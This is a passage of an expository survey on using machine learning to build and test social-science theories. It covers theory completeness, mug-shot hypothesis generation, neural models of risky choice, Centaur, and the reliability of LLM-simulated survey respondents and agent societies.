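*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compares theories with an algorithm that contains no theory, to tell whether a theory predicts badly because it is wrong or because the data lack important information. The paper uses 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The algorithm is a lookup table, which predicts that a new answer will equal the average of the training answers for the same lottery. With so many answers per lottery, no rule that uses only the prizes and their probabilities can predict much better.

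Completeness is the share of the achievable error reduction that a theory delivers. If $E$ is the average squared error on held-out answers, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

The naive rule is that people value a lottery at its average payout, so a 50 percent chance of 20 francs is worth 10 francs. In expected utility theory, people can value extra money less as the sums grow. In cumulative prospect theory, they can also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

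| Prediction rule | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table (best) | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes 35 percent of the naive rule's error, almost as much as the lookup table, which removes only 37 percent because students give different answers about the same lottery. Much better predictions would require more information about the students. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up random sequences of coin flips, which people do badly, for instance by switching too often between heads and tails. The best theory of these mistakes, however, was only 24 percent complete, so theorists could still learn a good deal from those data without any new variables.

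A completeness score applies only to the data and variables used to calculate it. The Zurich lotteries all had two possible outcomes, and prospect theory might do worse on more complicated ones. A lookup table needs many cases with identical inputs, so it won't work for the Fragile Families data, which has thousands of variables for each family. Liang notes that researchers can instead estimate the best achievable score with a flexible machine-learning model, although a stronger model or more data might then lower the theory's completeness. If the flexible model predicts much better than the theory from the same inputs, the theory is missing something, even if nobody understands how the model works.

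### Theories that could fit anything

A theory may also be nearly complete because it is so flexible that it would fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this by fitting theories to invented data. For the lotteries, they generated random valuations that obeyed only a basic condition, roughly that people prefer more money to less. They then adjusted the theory's parameters to match each invented set as closely as possible. Restrictiveness is the average share of the naive rule's error that remains:

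$$r = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{d(\text{theory}, f)}{d(\text{naive}, f)}\right]$$

Here $f$ is an invented pattern of behaviour, and $d$ is the squared distance between $f$ and the closest predictions the theory or the naive rule can make.

Suppose a theory is 95 percent complete on real data. On three invented datasets it leaves 10, 20 and 30 percent of the naive rule's error, so its restrictiveness is the average, 0.2. Its score on real data is then not very impressive, because it removes an average of 80 percent of the error even when the behaviour is made up. If it had left 90 percent of the error on the invented data, the same score would be strong evidence that it describes something specific about people.

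Prospect theory was rather unrestrictive, even with only three parameters. A version with just the two parameters for misjudging probabilities did about as well on the real answers and was much more restrictive, which makes it the better theory by this standard. Testing on held-out data would not have shown the difference, because a flexible theory also predicts new answers well when it has enough training data. But the result depends on which invented behaviours a researcher considers possible, and there is no neutral way to choose them.

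In another test, a theory about how many steps ahead people think in simple games fitted most invented data badly but fitted data from real players much better. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (November 2026) treats flexibility differently, scoring a theory by all the predictions it makes likely, not only those that fit best. A theory therefore loses completeness if many of its possible settings fit poorly.

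### Naming what a model found in mug shots

Completeness measures how much a theory misses, but not what it misses. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) develops a way for people to name a pattern that a neural network has found. The paper applies it to the decisions American judges make, within a day or two of an arrest, about whether a defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The data cover 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23 percent of defendants.

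The researchers first trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the pixels of the mug shot. Its AUC was 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex. By their calculation, the face alone captures between a quarter and nearly half of what is predictable about the decisions, depending on the measure of predictive performance. Some of this overlaps with the court records, since a face usually reveals a person's sex. But the network's predictions stayed almost as informative after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, skin tone, attractiveness and three other traits from earlier psychology research, and people's guesses about whom the judge would jail.

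To find out what else the network had detected, they needed otherwise similar faces with different predicted risks of jail. They trained two networks on the mug shots, one to generate artificial faces and the other to tell them from real ones, until the artificial faces looked realistic. A program then altered an artificial face step by step to raise or lower the predicted risk. Two versions of one face had predicted risks of 13 and 41 percent.

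The researchers asked other people to name the differences, because they might have projected their own ideas onto the pictures, as people do with inkblots. The 54 paid participants each looked at 50 pairs, guessed which person was more likely to go to jail, and learned the answer each time. Their guesses were close to chance at first, but after 30 pairs they were right 67 percent of the time. With pairs of real mug shots, participants were right only 51 percent of the time. When asked to describe the differences, nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. An earlier trial with faces altered to look older had shown that the procedure could recover a known feature.

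A separate group of 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming. Well-groomed defendants had lower predicted risks, and judges released them more often. The researchers next generated new pairs that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavy or full face. The least well-groomed quarter of defendants went to jail 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter. Defendants with the thinnest faces went to jail 7 points more often than those with the heaviest. The gap between people charged with violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

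Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside data on 19,009 arrests until the journal had accepted their article. Because they had tried many models while writing it, they could have overfitted even their validation data. The main results were similar in the reserved data. This makes it unlikely that the two features are just interpretations of noise, which is the danger with folk theory.

The names cover only a small part of what the network learned. Grooming, for example, accounts for about 2.5 percent of the variation in its predictions. The procedure also depends on concepts people already have, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it could not have produced a wholly new one such as gravity. "Judges jail scruffy people more often" is a hypothesis about one cause. A theory would have to explain what judges take scruffiness to mean and predict where else it should matter.

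### Judges' behaviour and defendants' character

This study resembles the ones that infer character from faces, but Ludwig and Mullainathan insist that they predict the judge's behaviour and that predicting the defendant's would be phrenology. One difference is that their label, the jailing decision in the court records, is the very thing they want to explain, whereas a criminal record is only a poor measure of criminality.

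The possible mechanisms differ too. A judge sees the defendant, so a beard or an unwashed shirt can influence the decision directly, whereas either would be a confound in a study of criminality.

The pattern could still be confounded, because a defendant may look dishevelled as a result of drug use or poverty, which the judge may hear about in court. The researchers found that substance abuse, mental health and social class did not seem to account for the pattern. They also showed ordinary people randomly altered faces and asked them to decide as if they were judges. These participants also chose to jail the less well-groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often. This supports a causal effect of appearance, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

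The network's predictions also correlated with rearrest among the people judges released. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether judges could be using faces as a sensible guide to risk, rather than announcing that faces reveal future criminals. The correlation was only about half as strong as it would have to be to explain the judges' decisions. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have been rearrested, but the correlation would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among those released to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making mistakes. Rearrest is also a flawed measure of risk, because police may react to the same facial features as judges do.

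### A new theory of risky choice

Prospect theory was nearly complete on 50 lotteries in Zurich. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a much wider range of problems. People chose between two gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The researchers then trained a series of networks, each of which had to obey the assumptions of a particular class of theories.

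In the simpler classes, a person gives each gamble a value and tends to prefer the one with the higher value:

$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a possible payoff, $p_i$ is its probability, $u$ describes how people value money and $\pi$ describes how they weigh probabilities. Consider a gamble with equal chances of winning $10 and losing $8. Its average payout is $1. But for someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains, its value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16, or −3, so that person will refuse it. Earlier theorists had proposed formulas for $u$ and $\pi$. Peterson and colleagues let networks learn both functions from the data, and the resulting curves had shapes similar to those of the earlier formulas but predicted better.

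| Model | What the network may learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How people value payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The same, and how they weigh probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | When people switch between two ways of doing each | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything about the two gambles | 84.81% |

Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the model picks the gamble that most people chose. If we take coin tossing as the naive rule and the unrestricted network as the best achievable, prospect theory is about 93 percent complete and the mixture of theories about 98 percent. These figures are rough because a better network might raise the best achievable accuracy.

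The biggest improvement came when the researchers allowed the value of one gamble to depend on the other. Expected utility and prospect theory don't allow this because they value each gamble independently. The unrestricted network's results showed that this assumption reduced accuracy, but not what should replace it. Peterson and colleagues therefore trained more networks that could use only some of the information about the other gamble, and found that the other gamble's payoffs mattered most. They also looked for the problems on which the older theories did worst compared with the network. Many involved a gamble that was worse than the other in every respect, or a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

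From this they proposed that people use different strategies for different problems. In their mixture of theories, a person has two ways of valuing money, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. The person also has two ways of handling probabilities, either taking them at face value or exaggerating small ones. The way of valuing money depends mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and how widely the payoffs vary. The way of handling probabilities depends mainly on the smallest payoff and the number of possible losses. In the theory, people choose a plainly worse gamble with a small fixed probability.

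People can state this theory, and it contradicts the older idea that each person has a single, stable attitude to risk. The core findings held in a second experiment with 1,000 problems and new participants. But small networks still set the mix of strategies, so part of the theory remains opaque. It is also more flexible than prospect theory, which was already rather unrestrictive, so someone should test it on invented choices before giving it full credit for its accuracy. The theory describes what people choose but not the steps by which they decide, and Peterson and colleagues expect that turning it into an account of those steps will take human ingenuity.

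The study gives some support to Watts, because the researchers judged every theory by its predictions for unseen problems. It also gives some to Radford and Joseph, because the researchers could build the readable model only from parts that earlier theorists had supplied. With as little data as older experiments provided, the traditional theories beat the networks. Peterson and colleagues suspect that psychologists have kept their theories simple because they had too little data to support complicated ones.

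A similar gap exists for strategic games, in which the outcome depends on what another player does. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games and trained a network that predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did (*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, 2025).

### Computational grounded theory

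Theory is harder to get from texts than from gambles, because words do not have agreed meanings the way a gamble's numbers do. *Computational Grounded Theory* (Nelson 2020) divides the work between computers and people in three steps. First, an algorithm that needs no labels groups words or picks out those that distinguish some documents from others (pattern detection). The researcher then reads closely to find out what the patterns mean (pattern refinement), and uses further automated methods to check whether that interpretation holds across the texts (pattern confirmation).

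Nelson's study of feminist groups in New York and Chicago shows the kind of question this method suits. Suppose, as an invented example, that an algorithm finds that groups in one city often write words such as "clinic" and "council", while groups in the other often write "self" and "awareness". The researcher then reads the pamphlets in which these words are most common. In the first city's pamphlets, the groups might demand particular services from particular institutions, while in the second city's they might argue that women must change how they see themselves. The researcher might propose that the two movements had different ideas of how society changes. If so, the first city's groups should also name more officials and organisations, which a program can count in every document.

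Researchers use the algorithm only to decide where to look, and they develop the theory by reading. Their interpretation can therefore fail at the third step, which protects against topics that only look meaningful. Friese's complaint that such work is not interpretation in the original sense applies mostly to the second step, where the reading happens.

*Computational grounded theory revisited* (2022) raises a more practical objection. It argues that Nelson's approach relies on three unwarranted assumptions: that algorithms find natural clusters of meaning, that researchers can understand texts after limited reading, and that indirect checks are enough to make a measure accurate. The first seems doubtful, because a topic model set to produce 20 topics will return 20 however many themes the texts contain. The critics prefer a method in which the computer only assists. *A novel, human-in-the-loop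 computational grounded theory framework for big social data* (Alqazlan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also gives people a larger role.

Researchers who confirm a pattern in the same documents that suggested it also risk overfitting. They could avoid this by setting some documents aside at the start, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with arrests, or by predicting what groups in a third city wrote.

### Class in word embeddings

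Word embeddings also turn texts into patterns, but researchers usually start with a concept and use the model to trace it. An embedding gives every word a list of numbers, which a program adjusts until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar numbers. Each list can be read as a position in a space with many dimensions. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used the differences between pairs of opposites to find cultural dimensions in this space. Subtracting the numbers for "poor" from those for "rich", for example, gives a direction $d$ that runs from poverty to wealth. A common way to measure how far a word $w$ leans toward wealth is

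$$\cos(w, d) = \frac{w \cdot d}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "rich" is at (4, 1) and "poor" at (−2, 1). The direction is then (6, 0). If "opera" is at (3, 4), it scores 18 / (5 × 6), or 0.6, and "boxing" at (−3, 4) scores −0.6. The same words can be scored on a direction from "woman" to "man", which makes it possible to ask how a society connects class with gender.

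A reader can't interpret the individual numbers in an embedding, so the scores need independent checks. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the scores with survey answers and labelled historical data, and found that they reflected widely shared associations. This is evidence of what Jacobs and Wallach call convergent validity. The team then tracked the associations of class and gender in American texts through the 20th century and compared the United States with Britain. Researchers can't survey people from 1910, so embeddings give them a way to test theories of cultural change that would otherwise remain speculation.

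But embeddings are better at testing a theory of class than at producing one, because a researcher has to decide that wealth is a dimension of class and that "rich" and "poor" mark its ends. The scores also describe the people whose writing is in the collection. If most of them were educated, an embedding may show what educated people associated with poverty, even if poor people associated it with something else.

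### Centaur and the idea of a unified theory

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) went further than any of these studies by building Centaur, a single model of human behaviour in many kinds of experiment. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further on Psych-101, their dataset of 160 psychological experiments written out as ordinary text. In one type of experiment, participants repeatedly choose among four slot machines without knowing which pays best. Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and the transcript so far.

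In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than existing psychological models did, and that it also worked on altered and new tasks. They consider a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in every domain a crucial step toward a unified theory of cognition. Psychologists have long hoped for such a theory, in which one set of principles would explain memory, learning, choice and everything else the mind does.

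Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur reproduces behaviour without proposing any mechanism, and concludes that it offers no path to a theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference that a model that matches human behaviour also matches the processes behind it. A calculator and a child can both answer 56 to "seven times eight", but they use different processes to get there. To detect such a difference, a researcher would compare their mistakes, how long they take, and how they perform on harder problems.

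*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur is general. Choosing a slot machine and remembering a list of words are quite different activities for a person, but Centaur receives every experiment as a transcript and always performs the same task of continuing a text. It may therefore be less general than the list of 160 experiments suggests.

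The strongest case for Centaur is its breadth. Psychologists have many models that each work for one task, and it is hard to tell whether they are compatible. A single model that predicts behaviour in many tasks shows at least that there are regularities for a broader theory to explain. Breadth does not answer the objection about mechanisms, though, and some of the accuracy may come from leakage, if the LLM's training data included descriptions of these experiments.

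Researchers could apply the restrictiveness test by rewriting the transcripts so that participants behave in ways no human does, such as remembering the middle of every list best, and training the same LLM on the altered transcripts. If the LLM predicted the invented participants as well as the real ones, its success with real people would reveal little about the human mind. If it learned human behaviour much more easily, something in the LLM would resemble human thinking or human writing about it, and researchers could try to find out what.

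Centaur could also contribute to theory without being one, by playing the same role as the unrestricted network in the study of gambles. Researchers could pick an experiment in which Centaur predicts much better than the best readable theory, find the choices responsible for the gap, and propose a rule that explains them. If the rule then predicted new participants nearly as well as Centaur does, psychologists would have a theory they could state and test in their own experiments.

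## Language models as stand-ins for people

Centaur predicts what people will choose in psychological experiments. Other researchers want LLMs to replace human participants, at least for parts of a study. An LLM can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and researchers can put it through a dangerous scenario without harming anyone. Researchers have tried three designs.

In the simplest version, an LLM answers a survey as a person described in a few words, such as a farmer from Iowa. The idea became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real survey participants and compared its answers for each subgroup with the participants' answers. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples" and found that their answers often resembled those of the real groups.

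The second design simulates one real person. The LLM receives a long record of what a particular farmer has said, such as an interview or hundreds of survey answers, and predicts the farmer's answers to new questions. Researchers call the result a digital twin, and they can check its predictions against the farmer's actual answers.

In the third design, many agents interact, each played by an LLM. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 agents. Over two simulated days, the share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17 to 74 percent. This design is the hardest to check, because there is no real town to compare the simulation with.

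### Answers from a short description

Critics soon found problems with silicon samples. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play respondents from a large American political survey. The averages were often close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little and the relationships between variables were often wrong. Boelaert and colleagues found that an LLM's errors change from question to question rather than consistently favouring one social group, a pattern they call "machine bias". Researchers could subtract a constant error, such as a two-point lean to the left, but they would have to survey real people to correct one that changes direction with the question.

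Stronger models have not solved this problem. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the stronger models of 2026. Given only each person's basic demographics, the model correctly predicted 60.4 percent of their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. Always giving the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time.

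The simulated people's attitudes were also more strongly correlated with their political ideology than the real participants' were, at an average of 0.57 compared with 0.26. A researcher who used such a sample to study polarization would greatly overestimate it.

### Agents built from interviews

Richer information helped a good deal. Park and colleagues had an AI interview each participant by voice for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

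| Source of the prediction | Share of survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| LLM with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| LLM with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| LLM with the interview | 69.4% |
| LLM with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Smaller LLM trained on other participants' answers, with interview and surveys | 75.2% |
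| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Studies of digital twins often divide the twin's accuracy by people's agreement with themselves. By this measure, the LLM with both sources scores 92 percent, but always giving the most common answer would score 75 percent. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the most common answer and the person's own retest the LLM covers:

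$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 0.67$$

Demographic facts alone cover 5 percent of the distance, and the interview alone covers 50 percent. The retest is not a strict upper limit, since a good prediction of someone's usual opinion could be more accurate than a retest taken on an unusual day.

Part of the task was closer to looking up answers than to predicting them. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. The decision trees did as well as the LLM, but they needed other people's answers to the question they were predicting. The LLM did not, so it could be useful for questions that nobody has asked yet.

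The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did with money. In the games, participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the LLM with both sources had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21. The simulated choices were too close to those of someone who only wants to maximise their earnings. People's accounts of themselves may not help much in predicting how they behave when money is at stake.

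### Digital twins on new questions

The General Social Survey covers familiar topics, many of which also came up in the interviews. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They built digital twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to hiring by algorithm, and asked the twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 people.

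Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's, as a share of the scale. Random answers scored 0.629. The LLM scored 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, and 0.748 with everything, including hundreds of the person's other answers. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable, so the extra answers produced no detectable improvement over demographics alone.

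The extra answers did help the twins rank people. The average correlation between twins and humans was 0.20 with the full record and 0.15 with demographics alone. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the twins with the full record get the order right.

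A correlation of 0.20 is too low to save researchers much work. Suppose they survey $n$ people and also have twins of a very large number of others. They can use the twins to sharpen an estimated average, with the human answers correcting the bias, much as they can correct an LLM's labels of texts. If the twins' answers correlate with the human ones at $r$, the combined estimate is at best as precise as a survey of

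$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people. With 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.20, this comes to about 1,040 people. The twins would be worth 40 extra respondents, and researchers would first have to collect hundreds of answers from each person they copied. At a correlation of 0.6, the twins would be worth more than 560.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers stayed too close to the LLM's defaults, so they varied less than humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied too heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. They reflected opinions that did not come from the people being modelled, such as a more favourable view of hiring by algorithm. They also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than people's answers did, for example about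 hidden fees.

The twins also showed signs of leakage. People tend to stick with a preselected option, a tendency psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, which their training data probably described, but none in a newly designed one. A researcher who tested twins only on famous experiments would overestimate how well they imitate people.

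Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which is now old. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and none did better overall. Park and colleagues later checked for many of the same distortions with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that using interviews and surveys together roughly halved most of them, though not the excessive rationality. The newer model may be better at using personal information, or its task may have been easier because the questions were more familiar. Running the 19 studies again with a 2026 model would help separate these explanations.

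People's past behavior may predict what they will say better than a description of them does. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, had small LLMs predict how real users would reply to a post or news article. The models did better with examples of a user's earlier replies than with a written profile. Training on users' replies improved the predictions in English, but in Luxembourgish it made the wording more realistic while the meaning drifted further from what users had written. Even in English, predictions could be far off. A trained model predicted that one user would answer a complaint about a pointless meeting with "You should be grateful you have a job", but the user had replied with a laugh and "Story of my life".

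### State media in the training data

How a model represents a population also depends on who wrote its training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one source of bias through six studies. They first looked for Chinese state-coordinated news in a large public collection of training text. About 1.6 percent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with this news, but among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material.

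Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this news, which suggests that their training data included it. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news and general web text had weaker effects.

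The team then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who saw both answers in the same language, judged the Chinese-prompted answer to be more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer about half the time. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to favour a government more in the local language where the press was less free.

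The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they train their models. The experiment with Llama 2 is stronger evidence of cause and effect, though it used a small model. The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete the state-media phrases at substantially higher rates.

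Waight and colleagues studied models' answers without asking the models to simulate citizens. But their results create a problem for simulating public opinion in a country with a controlled press. Suppose a simulated Chinese factory worker praises the government. Real workers may hold that opinion, partly because they follow the same news the model was trained on, or the model may be repeating articles that workers ignore. The simulated answer is the same in both cases. Researchers could use an independent survey to distinguish them, but people may not answer frankly, and researchers have the most reason to want a simulation where surveys are hard to run.

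### A persona in three formats

When agents interact, one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so small errors can spread. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other gets none. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

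The researchers told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. They changed only whether this description was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times, with ten rounds per run. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

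A follow-up in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the largest gap in cooperation that each kind of change produced:

| Model | Format of the persona | Wording of the game | Format of the game's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
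| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 percent of the time with the paragraph and 23 percent with the list. Depending on whether they happened to write a paragraph or a list, a researcher could report that self-interested agents learn to trust each other or that they exploit each other.

Interaction made the problem worse for three of the four models. Against opponents with a fixed strategy, such as always copying the other player's last move, the change from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points. Against a copy of itself, it moved cooperation by 75 points. One early defection can provoke another, which may be how a modest difference between agents decides a whole game. For DeepSeek, interaction reduced the effect by about 9 points.

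Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. In the May paper, agents interacted mostly with the other side when few of their contacts agreed with them, and mostly with their own side when somewhat more did. This result is legitimate, because who knows whom should affect whether echo chambers form. But in the October paper, rewriting the personas as prose instead of bullet points also changed the network. GPT-5.2 agents still chose the same kind of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7 percent of the time, but the same target only 55 percent of the time.

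The two papers also report different results for GPT-5.2's sensitivity to other settings. In May, showing the agents more posts strengthened the echo chambers, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In October it was the other way round. Changes to the set-up or the statistical tests may explain the difference, but it suggests that even robustness tests need repeating.

### Matching the audit to the claim

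Ye and colleagues argue that the stronger a claim is, the more checks it needs. They distinguish three levels:

| Claim | Example from a simulated social network | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Echo chambers might form even if nobody changes their mind. | The result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. |
| Mechanism | Echo chambers form because people mostly know others who agree with them. | It also survives changes to the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the network and the measures. |
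| Policy | A site that shows users more opposing posts will weaken its echo chambers. | The strictest audit, because people may act on the result. |

Researchers can change the simulated world, for instance by adding agents or using a different network, or keep the world the same and describe it to the LLM differently. Ye and colleagues list 13 dimensions that researchers could vary. They suggest focusing on those most relevant to the claim, trying several reasonable alternatives, and using several families of models before generalizing about LLM agents.

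Their "audit card" has five steps. Researchers state the claim, decide which changes ought to affect it, and record in advance what would count as the claim holding up. They then run the changes and report the results, and judge whether the claim is robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or undecided. For example, if cooperation collapses when the payoffs change, the claim is limited to certain payoffs, but if it collapses when a paragraph is reformatted as a list, the result depends on the implementation and is weak evidence about cooperation.

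Ye and colleagues accept the objection that all research methods are sensitive to such choices, but reply that other fields have standard ways of checking, while simulations with LLMs do not. In response to the objection that full audits take too many resources, they ask less of exploratory claims. The recording step seems especially useful, because without it a researcher could decide afterwards that an inconvenient change was unreasonable. But an audit tests only whether a result is stable. If similar training data has given every model the same error about people, a result could pass every check and still be false.

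### Simulated players and human ones

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares 12 open models with published experiments on people to test whether simulated societies resemble real ones. The comparison covers five kinds of game and more than 9,000 runs. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and only one was specially trained to reason, so the results may not apply to the best models of 2026.

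In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People typically start by giving about half and give less as the game goes on. Eight of 11 language models started close to the human level, but none ended close to it, and seven gave more at the end than at the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time on average, and no model's cooperation rate fell in this range. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

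Bin Tareaf also tested whether the models were reproducing famous results from their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Usually both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject low offers as unfair. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, making it better to reject any offer below 40. Only the model with reasoning training used the correct cutoff. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, even though it would have earned more by rejecting them. Its cutoff was close to the one people use in the original game, so it had probably memorised the human result.

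### Piloting a study

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to match a digital twin to the task, because a conclusion that depends on an ability the twin lacks is invalid even if the twin's answers look accurate. For instance, a twin that never forgets would be useless for studying forgetting.

Piloting a study is the least demanding use of simulated respondents. Researchers can test a draft questionnaire on them to look for confusing questions, missing answer options or instructions that give away the hypothesis. A false alarm does little harm, because people will answer the final version anyway. Anthis and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers could already use LLM simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, and that the remaining obstacles, such as bias and a lack of variety, could be overcome. The evidence since then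 supports the first claim better than the second.

But simulations are a poor guide to how many participants a study needs. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the simulations with interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. If $d$ is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a common rule of thumb for an 80 percent chance of detecting it is

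$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. A true effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group. A simulation that inflates it to 0.98 would suggest 17, and a study of that size would miss the effect about nine times out of ten.

### Forecasting a result

A forecaster can use a simulation without knowing how it works, provided that it has predicted similar cases accurately before. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in dozens of American survey experiments and reported that its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Such predictions could help a charity choose which of 20 messages to test first, since the charity only needs a rough ranking.

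Park and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, but with only five experiments, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. In one of the five, the effect on real people was close to zero and not statistically significant, but the simulations based on demographics produced a significant one. A high correlation also does not mean that the simulated effects are the right size, as the inflated effects show. The charity could learn which message is likely to work best without learning whether any of them would raise enough to cover the postage.

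A good test of forecasting would use experiments run after the model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised the results. Forecasters would publish the predicted size of each effect in advance and compare their errors with those of a simple baseline, such as the average effect of similar past messages. A good record would justify trust in forecasts of the same kind of experiment, but not automatically in forecasts for a new population or policy.

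### Explaining a society

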